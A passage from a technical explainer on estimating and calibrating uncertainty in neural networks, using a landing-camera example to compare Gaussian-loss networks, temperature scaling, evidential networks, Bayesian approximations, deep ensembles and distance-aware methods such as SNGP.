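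Nix and Weigend first tested such a network on an artificial curve with known noise, using 1,000 points for training and 100,000 new ones for testing. They found that 67.0% of the new errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for a Gaussian. They then used the recorded intensity of a laser. The network was overconfident on new data, where only 88.0% of the errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training data.

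The laser recording contained hardly any measurement noise, so the predicted standard deviations mostly showed where the network had fitted the curve badly. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the learned variance includes all the remaining error as if it were aleatoric. A larger network could remove some of that error. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the noise varies with the input.)

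### Hard examples and vanishing variances

The same loss also trains the position output, and there the predicted variance has a side effect. The derivative with respect to the mean is

dL/dμ = (μ − y) / σ²,

so an example with a large variance hardly influences the position. Take one image with an error of 1 m and a predicted standard deviation of 1 m, and another with 10 m for both. Under ordinary squared error, the second image pulls on the network ten times as hard as the first. Under the Gaussian loss it pulls one-tenth as hard.

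This weighting is useful if the second image is noisy, since nothing in it could improve the prediction. Nix and Weigend found that the weighting improved the predicted curve as well as the error bars, and *Halo* (2026) reports the same benefit for time-series forecasts. But the second image may be hard to learn rather than noisy. An image of a low sun on wet tarmac may contain all the information needed to find the runway and still produce large errors early in training. The loss then treats those errors as noise, and the network stops improving on such images.

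*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly training with the Gaussian loss can go. The researchers trained a network on a sine wave with almost no noise. With squared error, it reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million. It had first fitted a straight line, with a large variance everywhere. When one stretch of the curve began to fit, its variance shrank and its weight grew, so the rest of the wave counted for less and less. In a second experiment, with a simulated sliding object, the neglected examples were the most important ones because they showed objects interacting.

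Seitzer and colleagues correct this by multiplying each example's loss by σ^(2β), treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the position output trains exactly as it would under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, at which the two images above have equal influence on training. For the sliding object, this cut the typical prediction error by two-thirds. For estimating depth from photographs, the task most like a landing camera's, it reduced the error by less than 2% and made the likelihood considerably worse. Other corrections change the form of the output. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses networks that output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ².

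Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this problem in their experiments. Many existing methods did well, as long as they trained until the mean had settled and then rescaled the variances on held-out data (examples not used in training). They consider another problem more serious. Modern networks have enough parameters to reproduce every training value exactly, including the noise. The training errors then approach zero, and the loss drives the variances to zero with them. Errors on new images do not shrink, but the network still outputs tiny standard deviations.

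Nix and Weigend had already guarded against this by splitting their data in half. They trained the mean on one half, froze it, trained the variance on its errors on the other half, and then trained everything together. Jordahn and colleagues omit this joint training. They take a finished network and fit only a small variance output on held-out data, leaving the network's predictions unchanged. Unchanged predictions also help with certification, as in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*.

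A trained network, however, may have discarded information that the variance depends on. Haze makes a runway harder to locate but does not change its position, so a network trained only on positions may learn to ignore haze, and its last layer may contain no information about it. Jordahn and colleagues therefore also connect the variance output to the intermediate layers, which retain more of the image's detail. Their method reached a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 (lower is better) when predicting the internal energy of small molecules, compared with −2.98 for the best network that learned mean and variance together. It did worse than joint training when predicting the molecules' polarisability.

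How much the two outputs should share seems to depend on the task. Nix and Weigend got worse results when the variance output had no hidden layer of its own. In contrast, *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), which predicts how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver, got its best results from a fully shared network, though by a small margin. Two separate networks did slightly worse on average, and their results varied about ten times as much between training runs.

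### Softmax confidence

A classifier needs no second output, since it already produces probabilities. Its last layer computes a number z for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

Suppose a network checks whether a runway is clear, and its logits are 4 for "clear", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "animal". The softmax probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest, 0.94, is the network's confidence.

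The usual training loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the true probabilities minimise it. With limited data, classifiers can overfit in the same way as the variances above. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the logits larger, which pushes the network's confidence towards 1 without making it more accurate on new images.

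A reliability diagram makes the result visible. Engineers sort test images into bins by confidence, and plot the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated network gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the images. Here is an example with 1,000 images:

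| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The ECE is 0.050. In the top bin, the implied error rate is 2% and the real rate is 5%. The gap is only 0.03, but a landing rule that relied on the 2% would underestimate the risk by a factor of 2.5. The ECE is also a marginal measure, so opposite errors can cancel within a bin.

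In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, and proposed correcting this with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits of the runway example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Engineers choose T to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished classifier.

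### How well calibrated are current vision models?

Recent measurements are mixed on whether modern networks are overconfident, although many papers still open by saying that they are. The vision models in *PaperScorer* (2026), which predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted, are overconfident. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy, with an ECE of 0.049 on one dataset and 0.069 on another. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), which classifies brain tumours in MRI scans, every network was underconfident. The best temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, and a temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. The cause was probably label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also describes CLIP and SigLIP,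 two widely used models that match images with text, as underconfident.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also state a confidence as part of the answer. These stated confidences are much worse calibrated than the softmax probabilities above. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident, often with an ECE above 0.25. The models have changed since then, but engineers should still test a model's stated confidence before treating it as a probability.

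The direction of the error depends on how the developers trained the model, so it must be measured for each one. Temperature scaling usually helps if the held-out data resemble the data in use. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that calibration fitted on validation data carried over to test data from the same source. In the tumour study, the networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation scans, but the test scans were harder. Scaling still reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, for example from 0.062 to 0.031 for one large model. However, the fitted temperatures made the probabilities too extreme for the test scans, and the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood stayed the same or got slightly worse.

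A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ between kinds of input. If a network's confidence is too low by day and too high at dusk, any temperature that improves one makes the other worse. Engineers could fit a separate temperature for each condition if they have enough data from each.

Labels can be misleading when they hide disagreement among the people who assign them. CIFAR-10H records this disagreement for a set of small photographs, each labelled by many people. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures to one label per photograph, as is usual, and compared them with the temperatures that best matched the full spread of human answers. The temperatures matched to the full spread were 26% to 32% higher, which means that single labels had left the networks too confident about ambiguous photographs. The effect on the Brier score was at most about 3%,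 because people rarely disagree about these photographs, but it reached 17% on a language task with more disagreement.

### Recalibrating a predicted distribution

A network that outputs a position and a standard deviation can be recalibrated by multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant, which is the counterpart of a temperature. In the opening landing example, the network gave a standard deviation of 4.5 m when the correct value was 5.4 m. If the ratio is the same across held-out images, multiplying by 1.2 corrects the estimate.

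The errors may also not follow the assumed distribution, for example because they have fatter tails than a Gaussian. Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects for this too. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) describe the method in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*. For each held-out image, the engineer computes the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the network is calibrated. If they aren't, the engineer records what fraction of them falls below each level and uses these fractions as a conversion table for the predicted probabilities.

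In the landing example, only 86% of the true positions are to the left of the network's 0.9 quantile, which lies 5.8 m from its estimate. In the table, this point therefore becomes the 0.86 quantile. The new 0.9 quantile is the network's original 0.938 quantile, 6.9 m from the estimate.

Dheur and Ben Taieb point out that a suitable version of this table has a guarantee for finite data. With 999 held-out images, the true value for a new image falls below the recalibrated 0.9 quantile with probability exactly 0.9, averaged over possible sets of held-out images, provided the new image comes from the same source. The guarantee is again marginal. It is also too coarse for the landing decision, which required distinguishing a probability of 0.0004 from one of 0.0027, because 999 images divide the probability into steps of 0.001.

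Dheur and Ben Taieb also tried recalibrating at every step of training, so that the network learned with the correction in place. On most of 57 datasets, recalibrating at every step gave a better likelihood than correcting only at the end, although each training step took nearly twice as long. They still needed a final correction on held-out data, because calibration on examples used in training gives no guarantee.

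### Evidential networks

None of these methods separates uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to a lack of similar training data. A classifier that gives a 50% probability of an obstacle on the runway may have been trained on thousands of similar images, half of them with an obstacle, or on no images like this one.

Evidential networks try to show how much evidence supports a prediction, in a single pass, by outputting a distribution over probabilities instead of one probability. For classification, they usually output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, one positive number α for each class. The probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of the αs, and a larger sum indicates more evidence. With two classes, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both give each class a probability of 50%, but the first distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 (standard deviation 0.29) and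 the second is concentrated near 0.5 (standard deviation 0.05). Sensoy and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Amini and colleagues extended it to regression in 2020 with a network that outputs four numbers describing a distribution over Gaussians.

This would be ideal for the landing if it worked. Without extra computation, the network could output one estimate of the uncertainty in position caused by a blurred image, and another of the uncertainty caused by having almost no training images with snow on the verges. Whether this can work depends on the loss function, because the training data contain only ordinary labels. A label records whether there was an obstacle, not how uncertain a network should be when its training data include few similar images.

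Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed the losses in use and found that they do not reward a faithful answer. The simplest of these losses averages an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. Take a coin with an unknown probability p of heads, and the Brier score. If the predicted distribution has mean m and variance v, then for an outcome y the average loss is

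(m − y)² + v.

Any spread in the predicted distribution adds to the loss, so the loss is always lowest when that spread, v, is zero. After six heads in ten tosses, the prediction with the lowest loss is p = 0.6 with complete certainty, the same as after 600,000 heads in a million tosses.

The losses used to train evidential networks favour overly narrow distributions, so developers add a penalty for departing from a flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. Bengs and colleagues show that λ largely determines how wide the predicted distribution is. They simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the width of the best prediction by its entropy, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a flat distribution. After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10, all from the same kind of data. They prove that if λ is too small, the uncertainty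 does not shrink properly as data accumulate, and if it is too large, the prediction never settles on the truth. They concede that their proofs may leave a range of values in between, but developers would still have to choose λ, and the network's stated uncertainty would depend on that choice.

A better loss seems unlikely to solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss on ordinary labels, for classification or regression, seems to reward faithful reporting of epistemic uncertainty in the way that proper scoring rules reward reporting true probabilities.

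A short calculation for the coin makes the difficulty clear. Imagine one forecaster who has tossed it a million times and knows that it is fair, and another who has never seen it and considers every p equally likely. Each has to report a distribution R over p and will then suffer a loss L(R, y) that depends on the next toss. For a forecaster whose beliefs about p have the mean m, the expected loss is

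m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

The mean is the only feature of a forecaster's beliefs that appears in this formula, and it is 0.5 for both forecasters. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for the expert and the novice, so no loss function can make a narrow distribution the single best report for the expert and a wide one the single best report for the novice.

### Replies to the objection

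*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to further losses and describes the resulting epistemic measures as relative rather than absolute. Engineers may not need absolute values, since a relative measure could still serve as the fault detector that Aravantinos and Schlicht have in mind. But they would have to test whether bad predictions on unfamiliar images get higher values than good ones, because nothing in the loss guarantees it. A relative measure also gives no probability to compare with the cost ratio in the landing rule.

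Another reply is to stop learning epistemic uncertainty from labels. Some single-pass methods instead measure how far an image is from the training data in the network's feature space. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these among the best for recognising unfamiliar inputs with little computation. However, training can compress the features so much that very different images end up close together, a weakness that Jordahn and colleagues also discuss. Bengs and colleagues themselves think that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, starting from explicit prior assumptions and updating them with data.

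The most constructive response is to change the data instead of the loss. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast, and that gives a probability of 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell which is which. With one label per scan, both cases produce half "yes" and half "no" labels, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

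Suppose that two doctors label each scan independently. They disagree on about half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if the scans are clear. If they disagree on 20% of the scans, the aleatoric variance is 0.10, because two independent labels for a scan with a true probability p of a "yes" differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the aleatoric variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the group. The total variance of a 50% prediction is 0.25, so the remaining 0.15 is epistemic, and a better model could in principle remove it.

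Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if its predicted distribution over probabilities matches the mixture of true probabilities among all inputs that receive the same prediction. They prove, without assumptions about how the data arise, that the model's aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over those inputs. Perfect higher-order calibration would need unlimited labels per input. With k labels per input, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and two labels are enough for the variance split above. Engineers can also make an already trained classifier higher-order calibrated by grouping inputs with the same prediction and estimating the mixture in each group.

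This is compatible with the proof by Bengs and colleagues, which covers only single labels. They remark in their first paper that the problem would change if training compared predictions with whole distributions instead of individual outcomes.

Extra labels are not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur only once per patient. The landing network has the same limitation, since the aircraft had only one true position when the camera took each picture, so measuring it again adds nothing. Two people could mark the runway's corners independently, but their disagreement would show how ambiguous the picture is to people, not how the true positions vary among images that look the same to the network. The guarantee is also an average over inputs from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not extend to a runway unlike any in the data.

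A single network can therefore give the landing system an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty that takes little compute, but the estimate also includes any error that training has not removed. Once engineers have recalibrated it on held-out images, they can use it on images from the same source. A hazy image will get a larger standard deviation than a clear one if the training data included haze. If the data included no runways with snow on the verges, the network might output a standard deviation of 4.5 m or 45 m for such a runway, and training would have done nothing to make either figure right.

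## Bayesian networks and ensembles: uncertainty from many models

Suppose engineers train the landing network five times, each time starting from different random weights (parameters). All five copies fit the training images about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Their estimates of the aircraft's position agree to within half a metre on a dry runway, but may differ by 10 m when there is snow on the verges, because the training images did not determine how a network should respond to snow. An engineer who trained only one copy would see a single position and a single standard deviation, with no sign that an equally good network would give a different answer.

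Several networks can also help tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one, which a single softmax probability cannot do. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives an example with handwritten digits. If ten separately trained networks all give an image a probability of 0.3 of being a 2, the image is ambiguous. If their outputs are scattered between 0.05 and 0.8, more training data might resolve the uncertainty.

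### Averaging over the posterior

Bayesian statistics gives this idea an exact form. It treats the weights w as unknown and starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The training data D then turn the prior into a posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

Weights that make the training data probable receive a high posterior density. To predict y for a new image x, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights, in proportion to that density:

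p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior predictive distribution. If the weights had only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and these gave probabilities of 0.02 and 0.40 for an obstacle on the runway, the predicted probability would be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks with it.

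Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network. The output depends on the weights in too complicated a way for a formula to exist, and the denominator p(D) is itself an integral over all possible weights. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million weights, and even with only two values for each, the number of combinations has 7.5 million digits. The posterior also has many separate peaks, with badly fitting weights between them.

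Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the space of weights at random and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They approach the exact posterior if run long enough, but this takes far too long for a large network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study that used a great deal of computation to obtain a reference posterior with such a method, and found that faster approximations, which engineers have to use anyway, often differed from it substantially.

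### Four approximations

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training therefore has to find two numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. It looks for the q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the posterior, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The posterior is unknown, but minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising

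E_q[ ln p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) ),

which contains only quantities that a computer can estimate. The expectation is high when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the KL term keeps q close to the prior. In each training step, the computer draws a value for every weight, computes the loss on a few images, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. To make a prediction, it draws S sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs. Training costs about twice as much as for an ordinary network, and prediction S times as much.

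Separate Gaussians can't represent correlations between weights, so they are too narrow. For example, two weights might each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 because the output depends mainly on the difference between them. The best pair of separate Gaussians then gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.44. In addition, q usually settles on one peak of the posterior and misses the others. The underestimate can be extreme. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that Flipout, a variational method, produced no epistemic uncertainty.

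Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing design. Dropout began as a way to limit overfitting. Each training step sets a random share of the network's intermediate values to zero. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, passing the same image through the network many times, and using the mean and variance of the outputs. They showed that this is a form of variational inference. Training takes the same amount of computation as usual, but prediction again needs S passes. If one pass takes 5 milliseconds, 100 passes take half a second unless the hardware can run them in parallel. A camera that takes ten images a second would take five more in that time.

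Another difficulty is that the estimated uncertainty depends on the dropout rate. Suppose one intermediate value contributes 1 m to the predicted position. With the usual scaling and fixed weights, dropping it with probability 0.5 produces a standard deviation of 1 m, while dropping it with probability 0.1 produces 0.33 m. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) repeats the objection that any credible approximation to a posterior should depend on the training data, whereas engineers usually set the dropout rate without tuning it to those data. Some later variants learn the rate.

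The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Around its weights, the training loss has roughly the shape of a bowl, and for a single weight with trained value ŵ this means

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ h (w − ŵ)²,

where h is the second derivative. If L is the negative logarithm of the posterior, this bowl corresponds to a Gaussian with mean ŵ and variance 1/h. A steep bowl with h = 100 gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and a shallow one with h = 4 gives it 0.5. With many weights, h becomes the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives. The epistemic variance of a prediction is then approximately gᵀH⁻¹g, where g contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

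For 25 million weights, the Hessian would have about 6 × 10^14 entries. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts, which replace the Hessian with the Fisher information (computable from first derivatives), then store it as products of small matrices or keep only its main directions. Most engineers simplify further by applying the method to the last layer alone. A last layer that turns 512 features into two outputs has only 1,024 weights, and a laptop can invert that Hessian in under a second. Prediction needs one pass and a little matrix algebra, and the finished network doesn't have to be retrained, which again helps with certification. However, a last-layer method treats the features as certain, so it can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded, such as the presence of snow.

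Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, need the least theory. Engineers train M networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training examples. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, as in Nix and Weigend's method, and the ensemble averages the M predicted distributions. Training and prediction each take M times as much computation as they would for one network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five networks is the common choice and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

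*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout for networks that stand in for crash simulations of a bumper beam. The ensemble has ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and the engineer receives a band of two standard deviations on either side of their mean prediction. The networks output no variance of their own, so the band measures only how much their predictions differ.

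Developers have tried to get the same benefit with fewer weights by having the ensemble's members share most of them. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member only two small vectors per layer, which rescale a shared weight matrix. According to 2026 work cited by Gillis and Trappenberg, these members compute nearly the same function, so the ensemble behaves much like a single network.

### Splitting the total

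Suppose three networks place the aircraft 4, 5 and 9 m to the right of the centreline, each with a variance of 1 m². With μₘ and σₘ² for the mean and variance from network m, and μ̄ for the average of the means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The average position is 6 m. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' own variances, 1 m². The networks' positions differ from the average by −2, −1 and 3 m, so the epistemic part, the variance between the networks, is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7 m². The total is about 5.7 m², or a standard deviation of 2.4 m. An engineer would conclude that a sharper camera could remove at most 1 m² of the total variance, while better training data might remove much of the rest.

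The figure of 4.7 is rough. If the three networks are a sample from a much larger set of plausible networks, statisticians would divide by 2 instead of 3 to estimate the variance of that set, which gives 7. Even with this correction, small ensembles give noisy estimates. With five networks whose predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated variance falls between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance in 95% of cases.

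The mean and variance also leave out the shape of the distribution. Suppose the runway's edge is 12 m from the centreline. Only the network that predicted 9 m gives an appreciable probability of being beyond the edge, 0.00135, so the average over the three networks is 0.00045. A single Gaussian with mean 6 m and variance 5.7 m² gives 0.006. With the opening example's threshold of 0.001, the aircraft should land if the three separate distributions are used, but go around if the single Gaussian is used, as it would be in a Kalman filter.

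For classification, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), measured in bits. With two classes, it is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a prediction of 50%. If p̄ is the average of the networks' predictions pₘ, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part. The remainder, the mutual information I, is the epistemic part. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains it as how much the prediction would change if we knew the correct parameters.

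If two networks both give a 50% probability that a runway is clear, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

The formula works less well for rare events. If one network gives an obstacle a probability of 0.1% and the other 2%, their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, which could easily change the decision to land, yet the mutual information is less than 0.01 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that when several networks spread their probabilities over many classes in different ways, the average entropy is high and the mutual information stays low despite real disagreement. Alternative measures compare the networks in pairs. The most sensitive of these,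 based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit, so a single network that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the result.

### Evidence on the split

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) report the largest test of whether these formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They reimplemented 19 methods and ran 18 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50 and five training runs per method. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions that the entropy formula can split. For all twelve, the aleatoric and epistemic parts had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. At a rank correlation of 1, both parts would put the images in the same order, so having both would tell an engineer no more than having one.

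Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the softmax uncertainty of a plain network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. So combining two separate methods, rather than splitting one, can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty to some extent.

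*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) disputes correlation as a test, since both kinds of uncertainty may really be high for the same images. It proposes changing one kind while holding the other constant, and checking that only the matching estimate changes. For a landing network, engineers could blur the images in one experiment and remove some of the training data in another. Valdenegro-Toro found that ensembles separated the two kinds best overall, but that learning one interfered with the other.

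A blurred image can also rightly raise both estimates. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of outlining a part of the brain in medical scans, notes that poor image quality both adds noise and makes a scan unlike the training data. If some members of the ensemble are more sensitive to this than others, their disagreement grows. An engineer who took the disagreement as a sign of missing training data might collect more scans instead of repairing a faulty scanner.

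Better labels help estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement between human annotators in training, and its aleatoric estimate correlates at 0.785 with the real ambiguity of the data. The disagreement between its ensemble members correlates at only 0.287 with prediction errors. A correlation of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance in a large sample, but it is weak for a fault detector.

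The most damaging problem for safety work is bias, an error that all the networks share. Suppose the true noise at dusk has a variance of 1 m², but every network places the aircraft 3 m too far left because the architecture handles long shadows badly. The squared errors then average 1 + 9 = 10 m². Each network learns to output a variance of 10 m², and since they all agree on the position, the epistemic part is zero. The total variance is right for dusk images like those in training, but an engineer would conclude that only a better camera could help, when most of the error comes from the model. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show more generally that unaccounted bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and reduces the epistemic one. They conclude that high-stakes decisions can rely on current epistemic estimates only when users fully understand these limits.

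Even with perfect networks, whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends partly on what the engineer intends to do. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares two uses of the same ensemble. If the engineer will deploy one member but doesn't yet know which, the disagreement between members is a separate, epistemic term. If she deploys the average of all members as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which is conventionally called aleatoric.

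For the landing rule, none of this matters as long as the total is right, because the rule uses only the total probability.

Engineers can also use the split to choose which images to label, by picking those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested this approach on two tabular datasets and one of small photographs, adding 1,000 labelled examples at a time. Choosing by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty, and on the tabular datasets most methods did no better than a plain network with randomly chosen examples. The researchers suggest that the estimates may be at fault rather than the principle.

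### Measuring the distance from familiar images

If an aircraft's computer cannot run five networks, engineers can turn to the single-pass methods that measure an image's distance from the training data. The best known of these distance-aware methods is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It replaces the last layer of a network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with the distance from the training points. With one noise-free training point, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale ℓ, the variance at distance d is

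1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. A full Gaussian process becomes too slow with many training images, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed number of random features (1,024 in Hofman and colleagues' tests).

For a classifier, a larger variance s² moves the probabilities closer to an even split. With two classes and a logit difference z, SNGP in effect divides z by √(1 + πs²/8). A difference of 4 gives a probability of 98% when s² is 0, but only 65% when s² is 100.

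The Gaussian process measures distances between features, not between images, so it works only if different images have different features. But a network may learn to ignore snow or haze, and give a snowy runway and a dry one almost identical features. The snowy image then appears close to familiar ones, so the variance is small. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent a network from mapping different images to the same point. During training, it limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch distances. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, the distance between two inputs after the block is between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times what it was before, so two different inputs remain distinct.

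The guarantee is weak, because even with c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. Hofman and colleagues set the limit for each layer at 6, well above 1, so this argument no longer guarantees any minimum distance. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of unfamiliarity, because a change in brightness alters every pixel while a deer on a distant runway alters only a few.

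Valentin therefore proposes testing for feature collapse directly. Engineers withhold part of the training data, such as all images with snow, train the network on the rest, and check that it does not map the withheld images to the same features as familiar ones. Like his separate calibration tests for each feature, this test covers only cases that somebody has thought of.

Other single-pass methods measure distance more simply. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats a low density as high epistemic uncertainty. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) uses the distance to the centre of each class.

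### How the methods compare

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods on recognising unfamiliar inputs and on calibration. "Low" means performance near or below that of a plain network's softmax confidence, and "high" means performance comparable to a deep ensemble's. Computing requirements are given as multiples of those for one ordinary network, where S is the number of passes and M is the number of ensemble members.

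| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 2 | S | medium | medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | medium | medium |
| Last-layer Laplace | added after training | 1, plus the Hessian | low | medium |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | high | high |
| SNGP | 1, plus normalisation | 1 | medium to high | medium to high |
| DUQ, DDU and similar | 1, plus regularisation | 1 | high | medium to high |

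These ratings are judgements based on earlier publications that used different networks and datasets, not new measurements. The rating for ensembles is based on independent benchmarks, while those for SNGP and DDU are based mainly on papers by the developers of those methods. The survey also cites work in which ensembles have a smaller advantage once the single networks are properly calibrated.

Direct comparisons on familiar images show much smaller differences. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of a plain network. Evidential networks scored considerably higher, but they also classified less accurately and lost the advantage when compared at equal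 accuracy.

The clear improvements in calibration came from the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling. Both use held-out data to adjust the probabilities, which probably matters more than whether a method is Bayesian. For almost all methods, estimated uncertainty had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with ambiguity, measured by how much human annotators disagreed about a photograph.

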